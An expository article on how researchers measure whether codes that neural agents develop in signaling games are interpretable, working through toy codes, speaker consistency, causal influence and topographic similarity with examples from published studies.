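# Measuring whether emergent communication protocols are interpretable to humans

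## What is an emergent protocol, and what would it mean for a person to understand it?

An emergent protocol is a code that artificial agents develop while training together on a task, rather than one a designer gives them. Typically, a researcher connects two neural networks by a channel that carries symbols and rewards both when one acts correctly on something only the other can see. The symbols mean nothing at the start of training. If training works, the networks end up with a code that lets them do the task, but no dictionary exists for it.

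The study of these codes is called emergent communication or emergent language. Its basic setup comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who described signaling games in 1969. The field grew quickly from 2016, when researchers began to have deep networks play these games. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 publications in *Emergent Language*. But according to *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026), researchers have not yet extensively studied the interpretation of the agents' messages.

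People want to read such a code for several reasons. One is to work with the agents. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, looked for training environments whose languages would carry over to new partners, particularly humans. A second is to learn about human language. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, argue that a code that arises from nothing in a simulation may shed light on how human language evolved. A third is to explain a model's decisions. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, describe a medical image classifier that plays a signaling game internally, so that its users can inspect short messages instead of hidden-layer activations. A fourth is to monitor deployed agents. According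 to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), their messages can drift from natural language toward formats that people cannot interpret without special tools, and this can happen for the sake of efficiency, without any push to evade oversight.

### The referential game

Most of the experiments use some form of the referential game, in which a sender sees a target and sends a message, and a receiver uses the message to pick out or reconstruct the target. In the version that Lazaridou and colleagues used in 2016, one round runs like this:

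1. The program draws two pictures from a collection that covers 463 everyday concepts (cat, apple, car) and marks one of them as the target.
2. The sender sees both pictures and knows which is the target.
3. The sender picks one symbol from a fixed vocabulary, which had 10 symbols in some runs and 100 in others.
4. The receiver sees the symbol and the same two pictures in random order, without the mark, and points to one.
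5. If the receiver points to the target, both agents earn 1. Otherwise both earn 0.

After each batch of rounds, a training rule adjusts the weights of both networks to make choices that led to a reward more likely. The reward is the only training signal, so no one specifies which symbol the sender should use for a dog. The two agents were simple feed-forward networks trained from scratch and tiny by present standards, but the receiver still found the target in 99 to 100% of test games.

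*Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) lists several of the many variants of this game. The receiver may ask for more information before it chooses, for example, or the sender may work from pictures and the receiver from text. In a reconstruction game, a variant that matters a good deal for measurement, the receiver gets no candidates to choose from and has to produce the target itself. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) used this variant with objects that were lists of two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 possible values. The sender turned the list into a sequence of symbols, and the round succeeded only if the receiver got every attribute right.

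The default measure in all of these games is task success, meaning how often the receiver gets the right answer (or, in richer tasks, the reward that the agents earn). Training already produces this measure, and it requires no theory of what the messages mean. But it depends on how hard the game is as well as on the code. Suppose the objects are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, and the sender names only the color. In a reconstruction game, the receiver has to guess the shape and is right half the time. In a game with two candidates, the other candidate has a different color two times in three, and the receiver guesses correctly in half of the remaining rounds. Task success is then 5/6, or about 83%, even though the code leaves out shape.

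### Three codes for four objects

A code that gives each of the four objects its own message allows perfect task success in either game. Here are three such codes, each with two-symbol messages.

| Object | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | aa | aa | ac |
| red square | ab | bb | da |
| blue circle | ba | ab | cb |
| blue square | bb | ba | bd |

In code A, a symbol's meaning depends on its position. The first symbol gives the color (a for red, b for blue) and the second gives the shape (a for circle, b for square).

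Code C has a word for each value: a is red, b is blue, c is circle, and d is square. Word order doesn't affect the meaning, and the color comes first in two of the messages and last in the other two. Chaabouni and colleagues compare codes of this type to English conjunctions, where "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats" mean the same thing.

In code B, the first symbol gives the shape, a for circle and b for square. The second symbol shows whether color and shape "match", if we agree that red goes with circles and blue with squares. It is a for a match and b for a mismatch. This code is awkward because no symbol stands for a color. To find the color, a reader has to compare the two symbols, since equal symbols mean red and different ones mean blue. Codes A and B use the same four messages, so a list of messages without their meanings would not tell the codes apart.

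Codes are usually described as compositional or holistic. In a compositional code, the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. In a holistic code, each message stands for a whole object and its parts mean nothing separately, so a code for four objects could be w, x, y and z. Boldt and Mortensen illustrate the contrast with English phrases. A "red car" is a car that is red, while a "black swan", in the sense of a rare event, is neither black nor a swan.

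Code B falls between these. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, point out that the textbook definition of compositionality is too loose to be useful here, because even a very opaque code has some function from parts to meanings. Code B has one, which took two sentences to state. They propose a stricter property, "naïve compositionality", which requires each symbol to refer to one value of one attribute, regardless of the symbols next to it. Code C has this property, code A has it if we treat a symbol and its position together as one symbol, and code B lacks it.

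Kharitonov and Baroni built a larger relative of code B by hand. Their objects had two attributes with 31 values each, and the two symbols of a message encoded the difference and the sum of the two values, counting in a circle of 31. Either symbol alone leaves all 31 values of each attribute possible, but together they identify the object. Naïve compositionality is not a full account of human language, which has idioms and irregular forms, and its inventors acknowledge this. It does capture what most researchers in this field look for when they hope that a code will be readable, and the scores that later sections apply to codes A, B and C are attempts to measure it.

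### Why training does not favor a readable code

The reward in a referential game depends only on whether the receiver gets the answer right. If we swapped a and b throughout code A, in both the sender and the receiver, both agents would earn the same reward as before. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) argue more generally, in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, that when sending messages does not reduce the reward, the game has many incompatible solutions with equal reward, so a sender from one training run cannot communicate with a receiver from another.

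Swapping letters does not make a code harder for a person to read, because they only need a new key. But code A and code B also earn the same reward. Two symbols in two positions give four messages, and there are 24 ways to assign four messages to four objects. In 8 of them, as in code A, one position gives the color and the other the shape. In the other 16, one position uses the same symbol for two objects that share neither color nor shape. All 24 earn full reward. With ten colors, ten shapes and ten symbols, there are about 10^158 ways to assign the 100 two-symbol messages to the 100 objects, and only about 26 trillion of them give each attribute its own position. Networks do not choose codes at random, so these counts do not predict which code they will learn. But because readable codes earn no extra reward, any tendency toward them must come from something else, such as the design of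 the network, the size of the channel or the way the pictures reach the agents.

Training seems to favor messages that carry little more information than the receiver needs. In the signaling games of *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019), when the receiver already had k of the n bits that described an input, successful agents' messages carried about n − k bits. An outsider who lacks the receiver's view of the situation misses whatever the message leaves out. Such messages can also make only crude distinctions. Lazaridou and Baroni note that a sender could tell two photographs apart by something like average brightness, with as few as two symbols, and some senders in the 2016 experiments did settle on two. Lazaridou and Baroni call it "wishful thinking" to expect that a code good enough for the task will also have other desirable properties.

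Codes that would otherwise be equally good can differ in efficiency if messages take energy to send. Bullard and colleagues had a sender communicate by moving across a grid, where longer moves used more energy and some meanings came up much more often than others. As long as no two moves use the same amount of energy, there is one best code, which gives the most common meanings the moves that use the least energy. A person who knew the energy each move used and the frequency of each meaning could in principle work out this code before seeing any messages. Most studies use symbols that take no energy to send, so a person can't work out the code this way.

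### Four things that "interpretable" can mean

When researchers call a protocol interpretable, they may be claiming any of four things, and these need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that an analyst can tell that the messages carry information. A statistical dependence between the messages and what the sender observes or does, which the literature calls positive signaling, is enough to support it. To show that the information has any effect, the analyst also needs positive listening, a change in the receiver's behavior that the message causes. In a plain referential game, task success is nearly enough to show both, because the receiver has no other way to learn which object is the target. The weakest claim holds for codes A, B and C.

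A stronger claim is that the analyst can map messages to meanings. The evidence for this is an explicit key or rule that gives the correct meaning of messages that were not used to work it out. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (March 2026) reports a case that meets only the weaker standard. A classifier that saw only the agents' symbols identified the situation 58% of the time, against 25% by chance, so the symbols carried information. The same test gave 100% on a code the researchers had designed, and they judged the agents' own mapping too opaque to interpret.

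*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) comes closer to a real mapping. It compares a list of candidate meanings with the messages of agents that steer a vehicle toward a goal. The messages carried about equal amounts of information about the goal's sector and the required steering direction, a little about distance and elapsed time, and none about whether the vehicle was already pointing the right way. This is informative, but it depends on the list. An analyst who tested code B for color and shape, one symbol at a time, would find the shape in the first symbol and nothing in the second, because the second symbol alone carries no information about either. To find the rule, the analyst would have to think of "match" or look at both symbols together. Once the rule is known, code B is fully interpretable in this sense.

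The code may still be hard for a person to decode. The third claim is that people who are given only messages can say what they refer to. The evidence for it is human decoding accuracy on messages the people have not seen before, reported with the chance level and a description of their training. A four-object world is too small for this test, since anyone who knows three messages of any code can work out the fourth by elimination. In the world of ten colors and ten shapes, a person who has learned 20 symbol meanings can read all 100 messages of a code built like A. With a holistic code, the person would have to learn all 100 messages separately and still could not read a new one. The result also depends on what people see. When Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the receiver with crowd workers, they had first trained the sender to attach English labels to its symbols, and the workers saw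 the English words. Their test is evidence about codes trained this way, and much weaker evidence about raw symbols.

The most demanding claim is that a person can learn the code well enough to send messages as well as read them. To support it, an experiment would have to train people, pair them with agents in both roles, and compare the task success of these mixed pairs with that of agents on their own. Sending brings problems that reading does not. For example, a person who understands code C might write "ca" for a red circle, which follows the code's rule, but the receiver has only seen "ac" and may respond unpredictably to the reversed message. Some researchers put software between the person and the agents. Boldt and Mortensen describe an interface that plots each agent message as a point on a labeled map, where the user looks up which cluster it falls into. People can work with agents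 this way, but they rely on the map for much of the interpretation.

What a person learns about a protocol may also apply to only one pair of agents. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* took agents from 25 separate training runs on the same task, tried all 600 pairings of a sender with a receiver from another run, and found no relabeling of the symbols that made the codes mutually readable.

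## Are the agents communicating at all?

In a simple referential game, task success is nearly enough to show that the agents are communicating. It is weaker evidence in tasks such as hunting prey together or dividing goods, where agents also observe the world for themselves and act in it. Their reward can rise because one of them has learned to move better, or because both have fallen into a habit that works without messages. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained agents whose messages looked informative by several common measures, but found that the agents receiving those messages ignored them.

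### Signaling and listening

Lowe and colleagues introduced the terms positive signaling (an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does) and positive listening (a message changes the behavior of the agent that receives it). In symbols, the condition for listening is

‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0

Here o is the agent's own observation, m is the message, and 0 is an empty message (a vector of zeros). The policy π maps these inputs to action probabilities, and the bars denote a distance between the resulting courses of action.

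These definitions are very loose, as Lowe and colleagues admit, and almost any agent with a communication channel will meet them to some degree. In practice, it is more useful to measure how much the agents signal and how much they listen. When Lowe and colleagues surveyed the measures in use at the time, they found that most captured signaling and only one had been designed to capture listening.

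### Speaker consistency

The signaling measure at the center of their study is speaker consistency, which Jaques and colleagues had introduced in 2018. It is the mutual information between an agent's message and that same agent's next action:

SC = Σ p(a, m) · log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of an action a and a message m. The researcher estimates p(a, m) by counting, over many rounds, how often the agent sends m and then takes action a.

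Suppose an agent has two messages, x and y, and two actions, left and right. Over 100 rounds it sends x 50 times and then goes left in 40 of those rounds and right in 10. After y it goes left 10 times and right 40 times. Each of the two common pairs has p(a, m) = 0.4, each of the two rare pairs has 0.1, and p(a) · p(m) is always 0.25. So

SC = 0.8 · ln(0.4 / 0.25) + 0.2 · ln(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

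If x always led to left and y always to right, SC would be ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, or one bit. If the counts were 25 in each of the four cells, SC would be 0. A value near 0.2 means that a listener can guess the next action from the message about 80% of the time instead of 50%, at least in a setting this simple.

The formula does not refer to the other agent, so an agent could score 0.693 even if its partner had no access to the channel. Context independence, which scores whether each concept has its own message, has the same limitation. A third popular measure, the entropy of an agent's messages, does not even capture signaling. Entropy is low when the agent uses few messages and lowest when it always sends the same one.

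### Two ways to measure listening

Jaques and colleagues also proposed instantaneous coordination, which uses the same formula but pairs one agent's message with the *other* agent's action. However, Lowe and colleagues found a case where this measure is zero even though the listener acts on the messages it receives.

Instantaneous coordination, which measures how well one agent's message predicts the other's next action, can be zero even when the listener uses every message. Suppose two agents play a game in which each picks action 1 or action 2, and a payoff table, redrawn at random every round, sets the reward for each combination. Agent 1 always truthfully announces its action, and agent 2, who can see the table, picks the best reply. The best reply to action 1 is action 1 in half the tables and action 2 in the other half, and the same holds for action 2. Over many rounds, agent 2 therefore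 plays each action half the time after either announcement, and the score is zero. The metric only detects messages that push the listener toward the same action whatever the situation.

Lowe and colleagues' own measure, the causal influence of communication, avoids this by working inside one round at a time and by changing the message itself. The one-step version runs as follows:

1. Generate a round and hold everything in it fixed, including the payoffs and what each agent observes.
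2. For each possible message m, read from the sender's network the probability p(m) of sending it in this round.
3. Feed m to the listener and read off the probability of each action, p(a | m).
4. Multiply to get p(a, m) = p(a | m) · p(m), and add up over all messages to get p(a).
5. Compute the mutual information between message and action for this round, with the same formula as before.
6. Repeat for many rounds and take the average.

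In about half of the tables in the random-payoff example, agent 2 has the same best action whatever agent 1 does, so the message doesn't change agent 2's choice and the influence is 0. In the other half, the best action depends on the message, and the influence is 0.693 if both messages are equally likely. The average influence is about 0.35, compared with 0 for instantaneous coordination.

If the sender is certain to send one particular message in a given round, step 2 gives every other message a weight of 0, so the measured influence is 0 even if the listener would have acted differently on another message. A well-trained sender in a referential game is often this certain. Giving every message equal weight in step 2 solves the problem and is closer to the idea of an intervention.

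### The matrix-game experiment

The agents in Lowe and colleagues' main experiment were small even for 2019. Each was a two-layer network with 40 to 100 hidden units, trained from scratch over 250,000 rounds. In each round, one agent sent a symbol, the other saw it and replied with a symbol, and then both acted simultaneously. The payoff tables were 2x2, 4x4 or 8x8, and the channel had 4, 6 or 10 symbols respectively. The agents' interests partly overlapped. Both could see all the payoffs, so the only thing left to communicate was what each intended to do.

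When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. They settled on one action or, in games of pure conflict, cycled between actions. To make the partner harder to predict, Lowe and colleagues then drew each payoff anew each round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. Speaker consistency rose well above its value for random messages (about 0.001 in 2x2 games), context independence also rose, and message entropy fell. Plots of the policies clearly showed one agent announcing its next action. By the standards of the literature at the time, these results were a success.

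To check, they trained the agents again under three altered conditions. In one, they scrambled the messages. Each agent sent a symbol as usual, but what its partner received was a symbol drawn at random, so nothing that either agent sent could affect the other. In another, they gave each agent separate networks for speaking and acting. In the last, they switched off the training of the message output altogether. The speaker consistency in each condition was:

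| Condition | 2x2 | 4x4 | 8x8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output not trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The agents' messages predicted their actions just as well when scrambling kept other agents from receiving them, so the correlation can't have developed because it was useful. Scrambling also made no detectable difference to rewards. In 2x2 games, agents earned 1.43 on average with a working channel and 1.42 with a scrambled one, with an uncertainty of about 0.04 on each figure.

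Measuring causal influence led to the same conclusion. Lowe and colleagues report minimum values of 1.386 for 2x2 games, 1.792 for 4x4 and 2.303 for 8x8, all of which represent no effect. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the number of symbols in each channel. The published procedure would give 0 when messages have no effect, so the reported values seem to include a constant that depends only on the size of the channel. The effect of messages is therefore the amount above the minimum. The average for 2x2 games was 1.408, or 0.022 above the minimum, while a message that fully determined the choice between two actions would add 0.693. Influence was within 2% of the minimum in 89.3% of 2x2 games, 97.9% of 4x4 games and 99.9% of 8x8 games.

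### Where the false signal comes from

The table of conditions already points to the cause. Each agent's network turned the payoffs into a set of internal features, and two separate output layers then read those features, one to pick an action and one to pick a symbol. Training the action output forces the features to separate rounds that call for action 1 from rounds that call for action 2, because a simple linear layer has to be able to tell them apart. The symbol output reads the same features. Even with random weights, it will tend to give different symbols to inputs that lie far apart, so the symbols end up correlated with the actions. This explains why speaker consistency hardly fell when the message output had no training, and why it nearly vanished when speaking and acting used separate networks. (It did not vanish completely in 4x4 games, where 0.124 remained.)

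Lowe and colleagues tested whether listeners could use the messages' accidental hints about an opponent's next move. They trained probes, small networks that predict the opponent's action from part of the agent's input or from its internal features. The probes did about as well without the message as with it, because the payoffs already contained the information the message would have added.

The result also held when the agents played repeatedly, with a memory of the last five rounds and a different training algorithm. For 2x2 games, speaker consistency in this setting was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the false signal could appear wherever speaking and acting share layers, which is a common design, but they do not claim that it often does.

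### Which measure supports which conclusion

They summarized their advice by asking whether a high score on each measure is enough to show signaling or listening, and whether the score must be high whenever signaling or listening is present.

| Measure | Enough to show signaling | Required for signaling | Enough to show listening | Required for listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency | yes | no | no | no |
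| Context independence | yes | no | no | no |
| Entropy of messages | no | no | no | no |
| Instantaneous coordination | no | no | yes | no |
| Size of the listener's message weights | no | no | no | yes |
| Reward gained by adding a channel | yes | no | yes | no |
| Inspecting messages by hand | yes | yes | no | no |
| Causal influence | no | no | yes | yes |

The weights in the fifth row connect the incoming message to the first layer of the listener's network. If they are all zero, the message can't affect what the listener does. In the matrix games, these weights were about as large as the weights on the payoffs, but the agents still ignored the messages.

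Instantaneous coordination is one of the more lenient measures. It is computed from observation alone, so it can be positive when both agents merely react to the same thing. For example, if a bell makes one agent send x and the other go left, x and left will occur together even if the second agent ignores the message.

The reward entry also depends on how the researcher makes the comparison. Deleting the channel from trained agents is a bad test, because networks often fail on inputs they have never seen, even if the missing part held no information. Lowe and colleagues therefore advise training one set of agents with a channel and another without. Lazaridou and Baroni also warn that a channel's extra capacity can help agents learn even if the channel carries no communication. A scrambled channel is the natural control, since it leaves the size of the network unchanged.

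Causal influence is "required" only in settings like the matrix games, where a message can affect nothing but the next action. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, point out that people take in new information all day but seldom change what they are doing at that moment. A listener may act on a message many steps later, or sensibly ignore it, and the one-step score will miss both cases. Lowe and colleagues suggest measuring the change in behavior over a longer period, sampling messages to limit computation, but leave this to future work.

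Agents can also exchange information outside the content of their messages. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that passed information to each other through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what they said in those turns. A test that swaps one symbol for another would show little influence, even though the agents are exchanging information.

### Listening for more than noise

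A listener can pass the 2019 definition very cheaply. Imagine a receiver that stays still when the channel is silent and walks forward when any symbol arrives. Its behavior with a message differs from its behavior without one, so it shows positive listening, but it treats all messages alike. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, call plain positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and add a number to it. An agent listens with sensitivity s if its response to the message it received differs from its response to at least s other messages. The walking receiver has a sensitivity of 0 or 1, depending on whether silence counts as a message. An agent is "sensitively listening" when s reaches the number of possible observations or the number of messages, whichever is smaller. (Where the number of messages is the smaller of the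 two, no agent can quite get there, since a message does not differ from itself. The sensible reading is that every other message changes the response.)

An experiment by Cope and Schoots shows that a listener that responds to messages may still ignore some of them. A teacher and a student look at three objects one after another, and the teacher sends a symbol for each. The teacher then privately sees one of the three and sends a symbol, and the student has to name the object. Networks trained with copies of themselves did this perfectly. Paired with a network from another training run, they got 39% right, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The students had memorized one fixed code and ignored the one their new teacher had just shown them. When Cope and Schoots shuffled the symbols at random in every game during training, success with networks from other training runs rose to 96%.

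To detect the difference without strangers, they gave the student a synthetic teacher that made up a random code for each game, and checked whether the student followed it. Ordinary agents scored 0, and those trained with shuffling scored 1. Like measuring causal influence, this is an intervention, but it replaces the whole code instead of one message.

### How recent work uses the tests

Some researchers have turned causal influence from a measurement into a training goal. Like Jaques and colleagues, *PIMAEX* (2025) estimates how an agent's message changed another agent's behavior, compared with what that agent would otherwise have done, and uses this influence to reward the agents. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) trains one agent to send messages that shift another's policy. Removing that objective slowed learning and lowered final performance in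 some cases but not all.

Rewarding agents for influence itself can help them get started, but it makes a high influence score weak evidence of useful communication. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky also argue that pressure on the listener to react immediately biases the pair toward messages that give commands and away from messages that describe the world.

Reward remains a common form of evidence for communication, but it can rise for reasons other than the messages agents send. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Krishnamachari (2026) train agents that exchange messages over a simulated radio link with interference and lost messages. Their system outperforms several others, and they report "genuine" signaling and listening, with agents that adjust how often they transmit to the state of the link. But much of the gain comes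 from a component, used only in training, that divides credit for the team's reward according to which agents reached which others. Comparing this system's reward with another's would not isolate what the messages contribute when the agents act.

Researchers have also applied these tests to language models. These models are not trained together from scratch, so most of their codes are not emergent protocols in the strict sense, but the question of whether agents use the messages they receive is the same. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three questions: whether a message format preserves the information the agents need, whether the sender picks out the relevant part, and whether the recipient uses it correctly. Final performance alone cannot distinguish these failures.

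*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) is the most careful recent test of whether agents communicate. It audits systems in which one language model passes its internal numerical states to another instead of text. Designers hope that these states carry more than words can. Zhang and Emu give the receiver either no message, the sender's message about the current problem, the sender's message about a different problem of similar length, or a message that the receiver generated itself with the same amount of computation.

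The third option is the clever part. Scrambled noise might upset the receiver just because it looks unlike anything the model has met. A message about the wrong problem has the right form and the wrong content, so it separates the effect of getting a message from the effect of what is in it. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for two sizes of the Qwen3 model on two sets of mathematics problems:

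| Problems and model | Message against no message | Part that a wrong-problem message also produces | Part due to the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, smaller model | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, larger model | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, smaller model | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, larger model | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the content of the messages raises accuracy by about five points, but the disturbance of receiving any message lowers it by about six, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the channel does nothing. In the last row, the channel raises accuracy a lot, but a message about some other problem raises it nearly as much, and the remaining 1.88 points can't be distinguished from zero. The samples are small, between 40 and 100 problems, so the figures are rough, especially for the larger model.

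A useful message does not always have to come from a second agent. On GSM8K, the smaller model did about as well with a message it had generated itself as with the sender's. It scored an estimated two points higher with its own message, but the uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, tested whether agents listen to messages that have no meaning agreed in advance. They had pairs of language models exchange ten bare numbers before acting in four classic two-player games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then measured the mutual information between an agent's action and the most frequent number in the message it had received. In single-round games, the mutual information was significant in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game, personality and number format. When random numbers from outside replaced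 the models' own, it was significant in 0 of 53. About 3 significant results would be expected by chance in each case.

This is a form of instantaneous coordination, but its main weakness doesn't affect the result here, because each combination keeps its payoffs fixed. Two other details call for caution. When the models were told only to output random numbers, with no mention of a message, the result was 23 of 57, so the receivers reacted just as much to numbers that no one meant as a signal. The second agent also wrote its numbers after seeing the first agent's. If it echoed them, the first agent's action could match the reply simply because both followed from the first agent's message. Swapping the reply for one from another run, as Zhang and Emu do, would show whether this happens. Buscemi and colleagues claim only a statistical dependence, and say that it does not amount to a code anyone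 could decode.

### What a used channel leaves open

The same reservation applies to codes that pass every test in this section. One example is code B, the awkward code for red and blue circles and squares in which the second symbol marks whether color and shape "match". If the four objects are equally common, the mutual information between object and message is two bits, the most that four objects allow. If we replace the message "aa" with "ab", the receiver answers "blue circle" instead of "red circle". Switching to either of the other two messages also changes the answer. With equal weights on the four messages, the causal influence is also two bits, so both signaling and listening are perfect.

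Code A, where one symbol gives the color and the other the shape, gets the same scores, and so does a code that names the objects w, x, y and z. Mutual information depends only on which message goes with which object or action and how often, so it does not change if we rename the messages, as long as no two get the same name. All 24 ways of assigning the four messages to the four objects therefore score the same, including the 16 in which, as in code B, one of the two positions marks the match instead of a color or a shape. To tell code A from code B, a measure has to compare the symbols in each message with the objects.

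## Do similar objects get similar messages?

Topographic similarity, the most widely used score for comparing messages with objects, measures whether similar objects get similar messages. The red circle and the red square share a color, and in code A their messages, aa and ab, share a symbol. In code B, the same two objects get aa and bb, which have no symbols in common.

The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve. In *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings*, Brighton and Kirby (2006) observed that phrases with similar meanings, such as "large olive pike" and "large olive tench", share most of their words. They simulated a chain of learners in which a meaning was a point in one square and a signal was a point in another. Each learner saw a limited sample of the previous learner's meanings and signals. To express a new meaning,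 it worked out a signal from those of the three nearest meanings it had seen. The first language was random, but after many learners, neighboring meanings had neighboring signals. Brighton and Kirby called such a mapping topographic and treated compositionality as a matter of degree.

*Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to deep networks that play referential games.

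### Computing the score

1. List every pair of objects. Four objects make 6 pairs, and 100 objects make 4,950.
2. Measure the distance between the two objects in each pair. The simplest choice is the Hamming distance, which is the number of attributes on which they differ.
3. Measure the distance between their two messages. The usual choice is the Levenshtein or edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one message into the other.
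4. Rank the pairs by object distance and, separately, by message distance. Pairs that tie share the average of their ranks.
5. Correlate the two sets of ranks. This is the Spearman correlation:

ρ = Σ (r − r̄)(s − s̄) / √[ Σ (r − r̄)² · Σ (s − s̄)² ]

Here r is a pair's rank by object distance, s is its rank by message distance, r̄ and s̄ are the average ranks, and the sums run over all pairs. The score is 1 when the two rankings agree completely. It is near 0 when they are unrelated and negative when similar objects tend to get dissimilar messages.

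The table gives the distances for codes A, B and C. Hamming and edit distance are always equal for two-symbol messages, so the figures apply to both.

| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | aa, ab: 1 | aa, bb: 2 | ac, da: 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | aa, ba: 1 | aa, ab: 1 | ac, cb: 2 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | aa, bb: 2 | aa, ba: 1 | ac, bd: 2 |
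| red square, blue circle | 2 | ab, ba: 2 | bb, ab: 1 | da, cb: 2 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | ab, bb: 1 | bb, ba: 1 | da, bd: 2 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | ba, bb: 1 | ab, ba: 2 | cb, bd: 2 |

In the object column, the four pairs at distance 1 share rank 2.5 and the two pairs at distance 2 share rank 5.5. The average rank is 3.5, so the deviations are −1 and +2. Code A has the same deviations in the same rows, so its score is 12/12 = 1.

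Code B also has four 1s and two 2s, but in different rows. Multiplying the deviations row by row and adding the products gives −2 + 1 − 2 − 2 + 1 − 2 = −6, so its score is −6/12 = −0.5. The score is negative because code B gives its most different messages to objects that share a color.

Code C has no score because all its messages are equally far apart, so every deviation is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. Yet a person could learn code C from a list of four words. Trained agents can also produce undefined scores. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) scored 200 snapshots of agents in training and had to drop 9 because the edit distances did not vary. The score would also be undefined for a sender that gives every object the same message, so an undefined score can come from a very clear code or a useless one.

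### The choice of distance

Code C fails because edit distance depends on symbol order. Suppose we instead count the symbols in one message that have no match anywhere in the other. The red circle (ac) and the red square (da) share an a, so their distance drops to 1. The red circle and the blue square (bd) share nothing and stay at 2. Code C scores 1, but code A drops to 0, because ab and ba count as the same message even though a red square and a blue circle have nothing in common. No single message distance suits both codes, and a researcher who doesn't know how a code works can't be sure which to use.

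The distance between objects matters as much. In *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication*, Guo (2019) trained agents to communicate about bags holding up to five objects of type A and up to five of type B. The receiver had to reconstruct the bag in one game and select it from several candidates in the other. Guo compared the agents' codes with a random code and with a perfectly compositional one that had a symbol for each number and each type. The compositional code described four As and two Bs as "wsyr" (w for four, s for A, y for two, r for B).

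Guo measured the distance between bags in two ways. Hamming distance counts how many of the two numbers differ, and Euclidean distance also takes into account how far apart the numbers are. Guo also used two measures for messages: edit distance, and an overlap measure adapted from the machine-translation score BLEU, which compares the single symbols and adjacent pairs that two messages share. These are the four scores for each code:

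| Code | Hamming, edit | Hamming, overlap | Euclidean, edit | Euclidean, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly compositional | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Agents, reconstruction game | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Agents, selection game | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Random | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Under Euclidean distance, the agents' codes score better than the perfect code. A bag with one A and one B is closer to a bag with two As and one B than to a bag with four As and one B. But the perfect code's messages for these bags are zszr, yszr and wszr, which all differ from each other by one symbol. Number words in human languages work the same way, since "two" does not look more like "one" than "four" does.

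The agents' messages changed gradually with the numbers. For five Bs and zero to five As, the agents in the reconstruction game sent tthh, thhh, thww, hhwh, hwww and wwww. No symbol stands for a number, but as the As increase, the t's disappear and the w's become more common. Hamming distance is better for testing whether a code has words for numbers, and Euclidean distance is better for testing whether it works like a sliding scale. Guo ran each setting only once, so the agents' scores are rough, but the hand-built code's drop from 1.00 to 0.24 doesn't depend on training. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2019), which studied similar bags, used only Hamming and edit distance and described perfect codes as scoring close to 1.

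The statistics also vary between papers. *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games* (2020) used Pearson correlation instead of Spearman's, compared both objects and messages by cosine similarity, and sampled 5,000 pairs instead of using all of them. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same distances, correlation and objects.

### What to compare a score with

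Even a perfect code can score below 1 with the usual distances. Suppose objects have three attributes with two values each, and a code gives each attribute its own position but uses the letters a and b in all three. The objects for aba and bab differ in all three attributes, but the edit distance between the messages is only 2, because deleting the first a and adding a b at the end turns aba into bab. This one pair lowers the score to about 0.98. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) therefore reports each emergent code's score as a fraction of a perfect code's score on the same objects.

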